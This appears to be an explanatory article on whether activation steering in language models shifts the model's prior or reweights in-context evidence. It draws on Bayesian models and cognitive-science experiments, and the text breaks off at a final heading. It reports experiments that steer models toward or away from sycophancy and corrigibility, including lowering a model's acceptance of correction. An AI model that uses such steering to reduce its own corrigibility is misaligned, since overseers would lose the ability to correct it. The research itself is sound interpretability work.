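# Does activation steering change a language model's priors or how it weighs its context?

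## What do steering, prior and evidence mean in a language model?

Activation steering changes a large language model's behaviour by editing some of its activations, the numbers it computes on the way from a prompt to its next word. It leaves the model's weights, the parameters set during training, unchanged. A developer can use steering to reduce a chatbot's flattery or make it refuse more requests without retraining it. Prompts also change behaviour, especially when they contain worked examples of the desired behaviour, and a prompt and steering can have opposite effects.

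Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) tested steering against in-context examples in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a fairly small open-weight model from Meta, whether various statements were something it would say. The statements came from questionnaires about a persona, for example a psychopathic one, whose answers the model seldom gives without steering or examples. Before each question, the researchers placed up to 128 in-context examples, which were earlier questions with the persona's answers filled in. The persona would answer Yes to half the statements and No to the other half, so the model cannot match it just by agreeing. In the same runs, they steered the model towards the persona or away from it. When the steering points away from the persona and the prompt fills up with examples of it,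 the two push the answer in opposite directions. Which has more influence, and whether steering that outweighs four examples also outweighs a hundred, depends on whether steering changes the model's initial leaning or the weight that the examples carry.

### Activations, layers and attention

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Braun (2025) describes how it processes them in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*. The model replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a change to every token's vector and adds it to that vector. The vectors carry mostly grammar and local word meaning in the early layers, and more abstract content in the middle and later layers. After the final layer, the model uses the last token's vector to compute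 a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and it selects the next token using those probabilities. Steering edits the vectors between layers, which are called activations.

Attention is the part of a layer that moves information between positions. At each position, it computes a weight for every earlier token and adds in information from those tokens' vectors in proportion to the weights. An example near the top of a long prompt can affect the answer only through attention. A steering edit at a middle layer may carry straight through to the answer, or it may change what attention in the later layers collects from the prompt.

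### How to build a steering vector

Steering relies on the observation that many features people can name, such as sentiment or truthfulness, correspond roughly to directions in the space of activations, and that moving further along a direction strengthens the feature. Researchers call this the linear representation hypothesis. Braun finds plenty of evidence that some features are directions, but considers the strong version of the hypothesis, that all or nearly all features are, almost certainly false.

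In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) found usable directions with hardly any data. They ran a model on the prompts "Love" and "Hate", subtracted the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations, and added the difference to the model's activations while it continued the words "I hate you because". The unsteered model continued with an insult, while the steered model wrote "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever".

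A direction computed from one pair of prompts is noisy, so contrastive activation addition, introduced in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023), averages over hundreds of pairs. The prompts are two-option questions about a behaviour, such as whether the assistant consents to a change in how it speaks. Each question appears twice, once followed by the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour and once by the letter of the opposite answer. The researcher runs the model on all these prompts and records the activations at one layer, at the position of the letter. Averaging the activations within each set and subtracting one average from the other gives the steering vector. The subtraction removes whatever the two sets share, such as the wording of the questions. If the answer showing the behaviour were usually labelled "A", the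 vector might encode little more than a preference for that letter, so *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) assigns the letters at random.

Imagine activations with only two entries, and averages of (3, 5) with the behaviour and (1, 5) without it. The steering vector d is then (2, 0). To steer, one multiplies d by a number m, the steering strength, and adds the result to the activation v at the chosen layer:

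v′ = v + m · d

With m = 1, an activation of (2, 4) becomes (4, 4). With m = −1, it becomes (0, 4), which steers the model away from a behaviour.

Panickssery and colleagues added the vector at every position after the user's prompt. They tried each layer of Llama 2 7B Chat and found the largest effects in and around layer 13. There, a sycophancy vector with m = 2 made the model call an all-dessert diet a great idea, while m = −2 made it give a short lecture on sugar and fat. In the 13B model they also measured corrigibility, roughly a willingness to accept correction. The average probability of the corrigible answer rose from 0.57 to 0.83 at m = 1 and fell to 0.45 at m = −1. Larger strengths degraded the text. Bigelow and colleagues use the same method, as does *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026).

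Steering adds the same vector to the model's activations whatever the prompt contains. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) counts this as a limitation because the method does not adjust for how much of the behaviour the context has already produced. The effect on the answers can still vary, however, because later layers are not linear. Braun reviews evidence that the effect varies considerably between prompts and is sometimes the opposite of what was intended.

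### In-context examples as evidence

In-context learning is a language model's ability to learn a task from its prompt, with no change to its weights. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the prompt states that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, then ends with "Marie Curie was". GPT-3 gives the highest probability to "Polish", although nobody had trained it to complete such lists.

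Their explanation goes back to pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of documents. A document tends to stay one kind of thing, a biography for instance, and a predictor does better if it works out which kind it has in front of it. Xie and colleagues call this hidden explanation a concept. An ideal predictor allows for all the concepts at once:

P(output | prompt) = sum over concepts of P(output | concept, prompt) × P(concept | prompt)

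The last factor depends on how common the concept was in pretraining and how well it explains the prompt, combined by Bayes' rule. Each additional example shrinks the weight of the wrong concepts relative to the right one by a roughly constant factor, until the concept that the examples share has almost all the weight.

The proof needs strong assumptions. Documents must come from a mixture of hidden Markov models, which are simple statistical processes that step between unobserved states and emit a token at each. The model must have fitted its pretraining text exactly. That text must contain the concept behind the prompt, and the concept must differ enough from other concepts to outweigh the mismatch between pretraining text and a prompt that strings unrelated examples together. Xie and colleagues did observe in-context learning in small models trained on synthetic text of this kind, but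 *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) correctly points out that the result is not a theorem about arbitrary prompts in natural language.

The evidence is mixed on whether ordinary language models update their predictions in a Bayesian way. Coin flips are a convenient test because the correct Bayesian answer is easy to compute. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) used 50 different phrasings to ask models for the result of a flip, and every model leaned towards heads before it had seen any flips. They then showed the models 100 flips from a coin whose chance of heads dropped from 75% to 25% halfway through. The predictions closely matched a Bayesian update that gave older flips somewhat less weight than recent ones. In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) gave flips one at a time to seven models of 3 to 70 billion parameters.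 The predictions usually moved in the right direction, but the smaller models often moved too little and the larger ones frequently overshot.

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, conclude that it is not. A Bayesian predictor cannot learn from data it has made up, so if it generates further observations and then predicts again, its prediction should on average stay the same. They report that models including Llama 2 and GPT-4 violate this requirement, with predictions that drifted as the generated sequences grew longer. A simpler mechanism could also produce much of the behaviour without any inference about concepts: attention circuits that copy whatever followed the same token earlier in the prompt. Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, tested the two explanations in Llama-3.1-8B using random walks over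 two hidden graphs, and concluded that both mechanisms probably operate side by side.

Studying steering doesn't require a model to be strictly Bayesian. The comparison needs a formula for how the probability of an answer changes as examples accumulate, and an approximately Bayesian one can work even if the model fails the test of Falck and colleagues. But a model that discounts old flips, or overshoots, departs from Bayesian updating before anyone steers it, so experimenters have to compare a steered model with the same model unsteered, not with an ideal reasoner.

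### Prior and evidence as terms of a sum

Bayes' rule is easiest to use here in log-odds. The odds of a concept are its probability divided by the probability of its alternative, so that 10% means odds of 1 to 9. The log-odds are the logarithm of that ratio: zero at 50%, negative below and positive above. For a concept c, its alternative c′ and a context x,

log [P(c | x) / P(c′ | x)] = log [P(c) / P(c′)] + log [P(x | c) / P(x | c′)]

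The left side is the log-odds after the model has read the context. The first term on the right is the prior, the log-odds before accounting for the context. The second term is the evidence, or log-likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the context is under c than under c′.

Suppose a model starts with a 10% probability of answering in persona, and each in-context example is three times as probable under the persona as under the model's ordinary character. Using natural logarithms, the prior log-odds are log(1/9) = −2.20, and each example adds log 3 = 1.10. One example brings the log-odds to −1.10, a probability of 25%. Two bring them to 0, or 50%, and three to 1.10, or 75%. A fifth example still adds 1.10 but raises the probability only from 90% to about 96%. Because equal changes in log-odds can produce unequal changes in probability, it is better to compare the effects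 of steering and of examples in log-odds.

Researchers have to infer a prior such as the −2.20 from a model's answers, because they can't look it up in the network. Gupta and colleagues use the answers their models gave before any flips, and say they are not claiming that the models are explicitly Bayesian. Bigelow and colleagues estimate the prior by fitting a curve to answer probabilities averaged over many prompts. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) uses each of GPT-4's answers as the data for its next question, over many rounds. This method works only if in-context learning resembles Bayesian inference.

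Behaving like a Bayesian also does not show that a model represents the corresponding quantities internally. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs*, looked for these quantities in Gemma 2 9B on a flight-recommendation task, using probes, which are simple classifiers used to read a quantity from the activations. They could decode a prior and a posterior from the middle layers of a version fine-tuned on an ideal Bayesian's recommendations, but not from the original model. Even in the fine-tuned version, when they injected a different prior, no single layer or token position accounted for the effect. The claim that steering changes a model's prior is therefore a claim about how its answers shift as the context varies.

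The two accounts of steering differ over which term of the sum it changes. On the prior-shift account, which Bigelow and colleagues defend, steering adds a constant to the log-odds regardless of the context. On the evidence-weighting account, steering changes which evidence in the context counts, or how much it counts.

Published steering scores do not readily settle the question. Panickssery and colleagues also combined their corrigibility vector with system prompts, which are standing instructions placed ahead of a conversation. With no system prompt, steering at m = 1 raised the probability of a corrigible answer from 0.57 to 0.83, a gain of 1.30 in log-odds. With a system prompt that asked for corrigible answers, the probability rose from 0.79 to 0.93, a gain of 1.26, which is nearly the same. With one that asked for the opposite, it rose from 0.53 to 0.59, a gain of only 0.24. These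 gains are rough because they are calculated from averages over 50 questions. Instructions are also hard to use for this test because an experimenter cannot add them one unit at a time, as one can with examples.

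## How would the two accounts differ in what a model does?

A researcher can plot a model's log-odds against the number of examples in its prompt, once with steering and once without. One formula for that curve covers both accounts:

log-odds = b + a · m + w(m) · γ · N^(1−α)

Here b is the unsteered prior, m is the steering strength and N is the number of in-context examples, all showing the same concept. The number a converts steering strength into log-odds, so steering adds a · m regardless of the context. In the last term, which is the evidence, γ sets how much evidence the examples give this model about this concept, α sets how quickly the effect of each additional example shrinks, and the evidence weight w(m) multiplies the total. By definition, w is 1 when m is 0.

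Bigelow and colleagues use this formula without the w. Their version is the prior-shift account, in which a differs from zero and the evidence counts in full at every steering strength. On a pure evidence-weighting account, a is zero and w changes with m. Steering could also both shift the prior and change how much the evidence counts.

The exponent on N lets each new example add less evidence than the last. In the earlier example, every persona answer added the same 1.10 to the log-odds, and evidence would grow linearly like this for an ideal Bayesian learning a fixed rule. Language models improve more slowly. *LLMs learn governing principles of dynamical systems* (2024), which had models continue numerical time series, reports that their prediction loss falls as a power of the context length. Bigelow and colleagues assume the same pattern for persona answers: the loss on the nth example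 exceeds its eventual floor by A/n^α. Over N examples, these excesses add up to about A · N^(1−α)/(1−α), and the researchers let the evidence grow at that rate, with γ = A/(1−α). Bayes' rule does not imply this slowdown. They added it based on earlier measurements. If α is 0.5, evidence grows as the square root of N, so the first example adds γ to the log-odds, the sixteenth adds about an eighth of γ, and the 256th adds about a thirty-second.

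The evidence weight w has a precedent in statistics. *Semiparametric inference using fractional posteriors* (2023) studies a version of Bayes' rule that raises the likelihood to a power between 0 and 1, which makes the data count for less relative to the prior. When we take logarithms, that power becomes the multiplier w on the log-likelihood.

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, fitted a similar pair of quantities to language models: a prior, and an efficiency coefficient that multiplies the number of examples. In small models trained on synthetic data, the coefficient roughly rose with the length of each example, as expected if it measures how much information the model gets from an example. In Llama 3.1 8B, they found that the training that turns the model into an assistant had lowered the prior probability of harmful behaviour but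 had not made the behaviour harder to learn from examples. The same question arises for steering, and their result suggests that a model's answers alone can be used to separate a prior from an evidence weight.

### One crossover, two causes

Suppose a persona starts at b = −4, with γ = 1 and α = 0.5. Without steering, the log-odds are −4 + √N. They reach zero at 16 examples, the crossover point N*, where the persona becomes more likely than not. If steering away from the persona subtracts 4 from the log-odds, the crossover moves to √N = 8, or 64 examples. If steering instead halves the evidence weight, the log-odds become −4 + 0.5 · √N, and the crossover also moves to 64 examples.

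| Examples (N) | Unsteered | Prior shifted by −4 | Evidence weight halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 (1.8%) | −8 (0.03%) | −4 (1.8%) |
| 16 | 0 (50%) | −4 (1.8%) | −2 (12%) |
| 64 | 4 (98.2%) | 0 (50%) | 0 (50%) |
| 256 | 12 (99.999%) | 8 (99.97%) | 4 (98.2%) |

A researcher who recorded only the move from 16 to 64 could not tell which had happened. Trying more steering strengths would not help, because for any value of a that fits a concept's crossover points, an evidence weight of w(m) = b/(b + a · m) reproduces all of them without any shift in the prior.

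At 64 examples, the two steered models give the same answer and differ only in how further examples will change it. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) illustrate the general point with coin tosses. An observer with no initial opinion gives heads a 50% chance after one head in two tosses, and also after twenty heads in forty. One more head raises the estimate to 60% after two tosses, but to only 51% after forty. Li, Wu and colleagues conclude that researchers should test a steered belief by adding evidence.

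The whole curve does separate the accounts. Subtract the unsteered log-odds from the steered log-odds at the same N, and the formula leaves

gap = a · m + (w(m) − 1) · γ · N^(1−α)

Under the shift, the gap is −4 at every N. Under the halved weight, it is zero with no examples, −2 at 16, −4 at 64 and −8 at 256. Between 16 and 64 examples, the shifted model gains 4 in log-odds, the same as the unsteered model, while the model with the halved weight gains 2. This comparison doesn't require knowing γ or α, because the unsteered model is the baseline.

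The gap at N = 0, where the prompt contains no examples, is especially informative. If steering only reweights the examples, there should be no gap there, because there are no examples to reweight. But the prompt still contains a question, and often a system prompt and chat formatting, all of which may affect the answer. If steering also changed the weight of this material, the effect would appear at N = 0 and look like a shift in the prior. An effect at N = 0 is therefore evidence against pure reweighting of the examples, but weaker evidence against reweighting of the context as a whole.

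A concept with a different starting prior gives another test. At b = −2, the unsteered model needs 4 examples. A shift of −4 brings the log-odds to −6 and moves the crossover to 36, while a halved weight moves it to 16. For both concepts, the shift adds 4 to the square root of N*, whereas the halved weight multiplies N* itself by four. This comparison assumes that steering has the same a or w for both concepts, which is doubtful if each has its own steering vector. A cleaner test would steer one concept with one vector, from starting points that differ for some other reason.

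### Can enough evidence always win?

Enough evidence can usually change the model's answer whether steering shifts the prior or reduces the weight on context. As long as the weight w is above zero, the evidence keeps accumulating and eventually exceeds any fixed prior. A lower weight only multiplies the number of examples required, by (1/w)^(1/(1−α)). With α = 0.5, a weight of one half requires four times as many examples. A weight of one tenth requires a hundred times as many, which moves the crossover in the worked example from 16 to 1,600. The accounts do differ in the log-odds, where evidence can overwhelm a change of prior but the gap caused by a reduced weight keeps growing.

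Statisticians have established similar results for fractional posteriors. According to *Bayesian fractional posteriors* (2016), when the ordinary posterior converges to the truth, the fractional one does too, at a rate slower by a constant factor. Mildner's *Asymptotics of Gibbs Posterior Measures on Infinite-Dimensional Hypothesis Spaces* (2026) proves that, under conditions on the prior and the data, ordinary and fractional posteriors both concentrate on the best available hypotheses, even when none is exactly right.

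In the formula, enough evidence eventually outweighs the prior unless w is zero or negative. If w is zero, the model in the example gives the persona a probability of 1.8% however many examples it reads. If w is −0.5, the persona becomes less likely the more the prompt demonstrates it, and 64 examples lower the log-odds from −4 to −8.

In practice, the size of the effect may matter more than its kind. Either a weight of one hundredth or a prior shift of −396 would take 160,000 examples to reverse, which at thirty tokens each is nearly five million tokens of prompt. Ordinary steering is unlikely to produce shifts that large, but they show that an effect is not necessarily quick to reverse just because it only changes the prior.

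The argument also assumes that evidence grows without limit, as N^(1−α) does when α is below 1. Gupta and colleagues found that older flips are discounted, which casts doubt on this assumption. If each new flip multiplies the influence of all earlier ones by 0.9, the total evidence never exceeds that of ten fresh flips. With such a limit, a constant push from steering could keep its effect however long the prompt is, provided that steering renews the push at every step and the model does not discount it along with the old flips. Data on a hundred or so examples may fit a slowly growing curve and a capped one almost equally well, although the two predict different behavior on very long prompts.

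### When a constant gap disappears from view

If steering shifts the log-odds by exactly −4 at every prompt length, the gap in probability still varies. It is under 2 percentage points with no examples, 48 points with 16, 76 points with 36, and 0.03 points with 256. The gap is small at both extremes because a fixed shift in log-odds barely changes a probability that is close to 0 or 1. Someone who looked only at the percentages would wrongly conclude that steering grew much stronger as the prompt lengthened and then wore off.

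*On interpretation of interactions* (Loftus, 1978) pointed out that when the effect of one factor seems to depend on another, changing the scale of measurement can often remove that dependence, or create one where there was none. *On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) uses the example of forgetting. After a long enough delay, people recall almost nothing, however well they learned the material, so large initial differences in recall must shrink. This does not show that well-learned material fades faster. The dependence remains under every rescaling that preserves order only if the curves cross.

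A smaller steering effect in long prompts is therefore evidence of a changed evidence weight only if it also appears in log-odds. The same is true of a larger effect in the middle of the curve. This problem arises in the persona experiment of Bigelow and colleagues, where the answers are close to the ceiling at long contexts for every steering strength within the range they model.

Data from the extremes remain unreliable even after conversion to log-odds. If a model answers at random on one question in a hundred, for reasons unrelated to the persona, its probability can never exceed 99.5%. True log-odds of 12 and 8 would then show up as roughly 5.3 and 5.2, shrinking a gap of 4 to about 0.1. At the bottom of the scale, sampling makes low rates hard to tell apart. A hundred sampled answers would contain about two in persona if the true rate were 1.8%, and probably none if it were 0.03%, but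 even at 1.8%, one set of a hundred in six would contain none. Reading the probabilities directly from the model is better than counting answers, and the most trustworthy comparisons come from the steep middle of the curve.

### Other effects that imitate a shift or a weight

Steering might change the weight of evidence for a concept without changing the weight of evidence against it. Suppose a prompt contains examples worth 6 in log-odds on each side. Halving both weights leaves the balance at zero. Halving only the favourable one gives 3 − 6 = −3, the same result as a prior shift of −3. If the researcher then doubles the evidence on both sides, a prior shift still gives −3, but the uneven weighting gives −6. Prompts in which every example favours the persona cannot show whether the weighting is uneven. The unsteered model may already weigh evidence unevenly, as *In-context learning agents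 are asymmetric belief updaters* (2024) argues, so the baseline must again come from the same model without steering.

The effect of steering might also build up if it acts on every token. If its push grows as −0.5 · √N, the result is identical to halving the evidence weight as long as all the examples favour the persona. Examples that show the opposite of the persona distinguish the two. Sixteen of them contribute −4, which brings the unsteered log-odds to −8. Halving the evidence weight changes this to −6, because the contrary examples count for less, whereas the growing push changes it to −10. If the push is instead proportional to N, at −0.05 · N, the model favours the persona from about 31 examples to about 209 and then turns against it again, because the evidence grows more slowly as examples are added and the push eventually outgrows it.

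Li and colleagues observed several of these patterns when they steered models that were predicting coin flips. Their vector was the difference between the average activations for records with 75% heads and for records with 25% heads. When they added it at every position, it shifted the log-odds of Llama-3.1-8B by a constant amount, as the prior-shift account predicts. In Qwen3.8-27B, the shift grew as new flips arrived. When they added the vector only once, at the end of the record, sixteen new flips removed most of its effect in two 8-billion-parameter models, but a neutral passage of the same length about a town library did not. Controls of this kind show whether the content of the added text matters or only its length.

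Their result for Qwen3-8B is harder to classify. The permanent vector did not change the prediction until new flips arrived, and then shifted it by 1.0 to 2.3 in log-odds. The model's sensitivity, the change in its predicted probability per unit change in the share of heads among the new flips, fell from 0.67 to 0.10. This drop suggests that the model gave the evidence less weight, but some of it is probably saturation, because a probability near 0 or 1 changes less for the same change in log-odds. If the unsteered predictions were centred on 50%, a shift of 2.3 alone would lower the sensitivity to about 0.24, and lower still if they were already off-centre. Making the same comparison in log-odds would show how much of the drop is saturation.

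Steering can also produce an output bias, which makes certain answers more likely without changing what the model has inferred. Suppose the bias adds 2 to the log-odds of "Yes" on every question. Because the persona questionnaires balance "Yes" and "No" answers, this raises the persona score on half the statements and lowers it on the other half. The changes cancel when averaged as log-odds, but not when averaged as probabilities. A model that would answer in persona 90% of the time now does so on about 98.5% of the "Yes" statements and 55% of the "No" statements, for an average of 77%. A model at 10% rises to 23%. The average curve becomes flatter, as though the evidence counted for less. Any effect that differs between questions flattens the average in the same way, and Braun's review found that such differences are common in steering.

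Analysing the "Yes" and "No" statements separately before averaging addresses this problem. Samanta and colleagues similarly guard against a preference for certain positions in multiple-choice questions. They repeat each question with the options rotated, so that every outcome appears once in each position, and combine the results.

Strong steering may simply damage the model. If a fifth of the answers become random, the probability of a persona answer can only range from 10% to 90%, and the curve flattens at both ends. When Bigelow and colleagues steered strongly enough, this probability moved towards 50% even after long runs of examples. A complete loss of evidence weight would return it to the model's prior, which is 1.8% in the worked example, and an enormous prior shift would push it towards 0% or 100%. Because neither account on its own predicts an even split, they restrict their main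 analysis to strengths at which more steering still moves the answers steadily in one direction.

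## How does cognitive science tell a changed prior from changed weighting?

Since the 1960s, psychologists have tried to work out whether a person's wrong estimate comes from their prior or from how they weigh the evidence. Neuroscientists later asked a similar question about monkeys whose brains they stimulated with small electric currents. These experiments are the closest precedent for steering. Both fields vary the prior and the evidence independently and measure how far each one moves the answer.

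### Separate coefficients for prior and evidence

The psychologist Ward Edwards described two urns of poker chips, one 70% red and 30% blue, the other the reverse. Someone picks an urn at random and draws eight red chips and four blue ones. Most people put the chance that this is the mostly red urn at 70% or 80%, but Bayes' rule gives 97%. In log-odds, each red chip adds log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85, and each blue chip subtracts the same amount, so the net four red chips add 3.39. Someone who answers 70% has log-odds of only 0.85. The prior contributes nothing because both urns were equally likely at the start, so this person has given the evidence a weight of 0.25. Edwards and his student Lawrence Phillips ran such experiments, and psychologists came to call the shortfall conservatism.

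If one urn is more likely at the start, the prior matters too. In 1980 the economist David Grether gave each its own coefficient:

reported log-odds = c · evidence + d · prior log-odds + error

The coefficient c is the weight on the evidence, called w in the steering formula, and d is how much of the prior carries over into the answer. For a Bayesian, both equal 1. Grether told participants that the chance of one source was 1/3, 1/2 or 2/3, showed them six draws and asked them to guess which source the draws came from. Participants gave the prior too little weight relative to the draws, which is called base-rate neglect. Because they guessed a source and never stated a probability, Grether could estimate only the ratio of c to d, not either value. Researchers who can read a language model's probabilities directly can estimate both.

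In pooled data from 16 papers where participants saw all the draws at once, c was about 0.20 and d about 0.60. In the experiments where participants were paid for accuracy, c was 0.38 and d was 0.43. People underweight both terms, so they can be conservative and neglect base rates at the same time. When the draws came one at a time, c averaged 0.53 and d averaged 0.88 across eight papers. But *Fooling Yourself* (2026) reports overreaction to informative clues, with an evidence coefficient above its Bayesian value, even though the coefficient on participants' earlier log-odds was again below 1.

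In the pooled data, c also falls as samples get larger, from an average of 0.70 for a single draw. A low weight per example in a long prompt therefore suggests an effect of steering only if the same model gives the examples more weight without steering.

The steering formula assumes that the unsteered prior b always counts in full, whereas Grether's d lets the prior's weight vary. If steering halved the weight of a prior of −4, the log-odds would rise by 2 regardless of the number of examples, the same as if steering had shifted the prior by +2. So an experiment with one starting prior can't distinguish a change in the prior's weight from a shift in the prior. With a second starting prior of −2, a shift would still add 2, but halving the weight would add only 1.

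The regression has two practical problems. First, some people report a probability of exactly 0 or 1, for which the log-odds are infinite. *Who is More Bayesian* (2025) keeps these answers by treating them as beliefs beyond a lower or upper threshold, and estimates the thresholds from the data. Second, a single average coefficient may describe nobody. If half the participants ignored the evidence and half weighed it correctly, the average weight would be 0.5. The paper therefore also fits mixtures of several types of participant. The same problem could arise with a steering vector that blocks the examples' influence in some prompts but not in others.

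### Criterion and sensitivity

Signal detection theory works with choices instead of stated probabilities. It treats a yes-or-no judgement as a comparison between a noisy internal signal and a cut-off, the criterion. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average signals in two conditions, measured in standard deviations of the noise. With H for the rate of "yes" answers when the target is present, F for the rate when it is absent, and z for the function that turns a probability into standard deviations on a normal curve,

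d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

For steering, H could be the rate of persona answers after examples of the persona, and F the rate after examples of its opposite. Suppose H is 84% and F is 16% without steering, so d′ is about 2 and the criterion is 0. If steering away from the persona moves the criterion by 1, the rates fall to 50% and 2%, and d′ is still 2. If steering halves d′ instead, the rates become 69% and 31%. A changed prior moves both rates in the same direction, while a lower evidence weight moves them toward each other.

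Newsome, Britten and colleagues (1990) used signal detection theory to compare how well monkeys and single neurons in their brains could distinguish directions of motion. The monkeys watched flickering dots, some of which moved together while the rest moved at random, and reported the direction of the shared movement. The researchers recorded from 60 neurons in area MT, a part of the visual cortex whose neurons each respond most to one direction of motion. They calculated how well an observer could judge the direction from one neuron's firing alone. For 76% of the neurons, the weakest motion that such an observer could reliably detect was within a factor of two of the monkey's own threshold, which made MT a promising place to intervene.

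Halving the weight of the evidence and doubling the noise both halve d′, so a lower d′ does not show why sensitivity fell. The criterion is also ambiguous, because a preference for one of the two answers moves it just as a prior does.

### Starting point and drift

Evidence-accumulation models cover response times as well as choices. In the diffusion model, noisy evidence adds up moment by moment until the total reaches one of two bounds. The bound it reaches determines the choice, and the time it takes to get there determines the response time. A prior in favour of one answer moves the starting point towards that answer's bound. Stronger evidence raises the drift rate, the average amount added each moment. Either change makes the favoured answer more common, so an experimenter also needs response times to tell them apart.

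Newsome and colleagues passed a weak current through an electrode in monkeys' MT on a random half of the trials, for as long as the dots were visible. MT is organised in columns of neurons that prefer the same direction, so the current mostly activated neurons with one preference. Across 62 sites in three monkeys, stimulation significantly changed the choices at 30, and at 29 of those the monkeys chose the preferred direction more often. The effect was equivalent to having an extra 7.7% of the dots move that way in one experiment, and an extra 20.1% in another. At two sites a quarter of a millimetre apart, where the preferred direction reversed, stimulation biased the choices in opposite directions. When the dots appeared in a part of the visual field that the stimulated neurons did not cover, the effect shrank greatly or disappeared.

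These choices alone did not reveal whether the current had acted like a prior or like motion. The later experiments on MT analyse such data with the regression

log-odds of choosing the preferred direction = β₀ + β₁ · C + β₂ · S

where C is the strength of the motion, positive in the preferred direction, and S is 1 on stimulated trials and 0 on the others. The current adds a constant, β₂, to the log-odds. An initial bias towards one answer could do this, but so could a fixed amount of extra motion on every stimulated trial, equal to β₂/β₁.

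Ditterich, Mazurek and Shadlen (2003) therefore let two monkeys answer whenever they were ready, and analysed the 15 of 20 MT sites where stimulation clearly affected the choices. Stimulation sped up choices of the preferred direction by 39 milliseconds in one monkey and 37 in the other, and slowed choices of the opposite direction by 44 and 58 milliseconds. This slowing counts against the suspicion that stimulation simply overrides the monkey's decision on some trials, because that would leave the timing of the remaining trials unchanged. In one monkey, stimulation affected choices as much as 13.7% extra motion would and response times as much as 11.6% would, which is close agreement. For the other monkey, the two figures were 27.7% and 17.4%.

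In *Microstimulation of macaque area LIP affects decision-making in a motion discrimination task*, Hanks, Ditterich and Shadlen (2006) stimulated a later stage of processing. Neurons in area LIP, in the parietal cortex, fire faster as evidence builds up for an eye movement towards a particular place. The monkeys answered by looking at one of two targets, and the researchers stimulated neurons that represented one of them. At 24 sites in two monkeys, stimulation again made choices of that target more frequent and quicker, and choices of the other target slower. But no single amount of extra motion could explain all these effects. In the first monkey, the effect on choices matched that of 2.1% extra motion, while the effect on response times matched 4.3% for the favoured target and 7.7% for the other.

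Hanks and colleagues used a diffusion model to resolve the discrepancy. They let stimulation change the momentary evidence, the accumulated total, or both in the model, and fitted it to the choices and response times together.

| Stimulated area | Change in momentary evidence (equivalent % motion) | Offset in accumulated evidence (% of the distance to the bound) |
|---|---|---|
| MT, first monkey | 9.3 (7.8 to 10.8) | −1.2 (−5.3 to 2.9) |
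| LIP, first monkey | 0.5 (−0.5 to 1.5) | 16.9 (11.4 to 22.3) |
| LIP, second monkey | −0.3 (−1.1 to 0.5) | 4.7 (0.6 to 8.8) |

Brackets show 95% confidence intervals. In each row, one estimate is clearly above zero and the other is indistinguishable from it. Current in MT acted like extra motion, while current in LIP acted like a head start. The researchers ruled out added noise as the sole explanation, because noise would speed up both choices and favour neither. They also ruled out a simple effect on eye movements, because stimulation changed response time by less than two milliseconds on average in control trials with a single target and no decision.

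A rough calculation supports the fit. Stimulating MT had about the same effect as adding five spikes per second to each neuron's firing rate. In the first monkey, the firing rate of LIP neurons rose from 42 to 69 spikes per second during a decision. Five extra spikes per second would be 18.5% of that increase, close to the fitted 16.9%. Hanks and colleagues call this calculation speculative. The direct comparison between the two areas also uses only the first monkey, because they did not stimulate MT in the second.

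The current ran throughout the decision in both areas, but its effect built up only in MT. MT feeds the process that adds up evidence, so a small change there is added again at every moment, whereas the current in LIP only shifted the running total. Steering at every token could likewise shift the log-odds by either a constant amount or a growing one.

Adding evidence also differs from changing its weight. The current in MT had about the same effect as adding a fixed amount of motion, whether the real motion was weak or strong. A changed weight would instead alter β₁, the slope of the log-odds against motion strength. Ditterich and colleagues tested for this by adding an interaction term, β₃ · S · C. Stimulation lowered the slope by 16% in one monkey (0.015 from 0.094) and by 28% in the other (0.031 from 0.111). In a steering experiment, one might report these reductions as evidence weights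 of 0.84 and 0.72. Ditterich and colleagues attribute the reductions to a little added noise, possibly because the current also reached some neurons that prefer the opposite direction.

Language models have no useful equivalent of response time when they answer in one token, because they do the same amount of computation for easy and hard questions. The number of examples can be used instead. An experimenter can stop after any number of examples and measure the log-odds, whereas Hanks and colleagues had to infer how the decision developed from the response time.

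### Rival models and data they have not seen

Researchers can also express each explanation as a full model, fit all the models to the same data and compare their predictions. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) does this with data from people who estimated ages, received a prediction from an AI system and could then revise their estimates. The candidates include a Grether-style model, which has separate weights for prior and evidence, and models of inertial updating, in which people stay close to their previous belief. The models are judged mainly by their squared error in predicting participants' revised beliefs on data held out from the fitting, because a flexible model can fit noise.

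The choice of what to hold out affects the result. The 64-example version of a prompt usually contains the whole 16-example version, so results from one make the other easier to predict. Holding out whole personas or steering strengths is a harder and more useful test.

Before fitting real data, researchers should check parameter recovery by simulating data from a model with known parameters, fitting the model and checking whether the estimates match those parameters. In the earlier example, the unsteered log-odds are −4 + √N. If each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5, measurements at 36 and 64 examples estimate the slope against √N with a standard error of 0.35. That is too imprecise to distinguish a slope of 1, which a prior shift leaves unchanged, from the slope of 0.5 that a halved weight produces. Measurements at 4 and 100 examples reduce the standard error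 to 0.09, which is precise enough. Researchers should also simulate data from each candidate model and fit all the candidates to it, to learn how often a wrong model fits best.

### Priors and weights in unsteered language models

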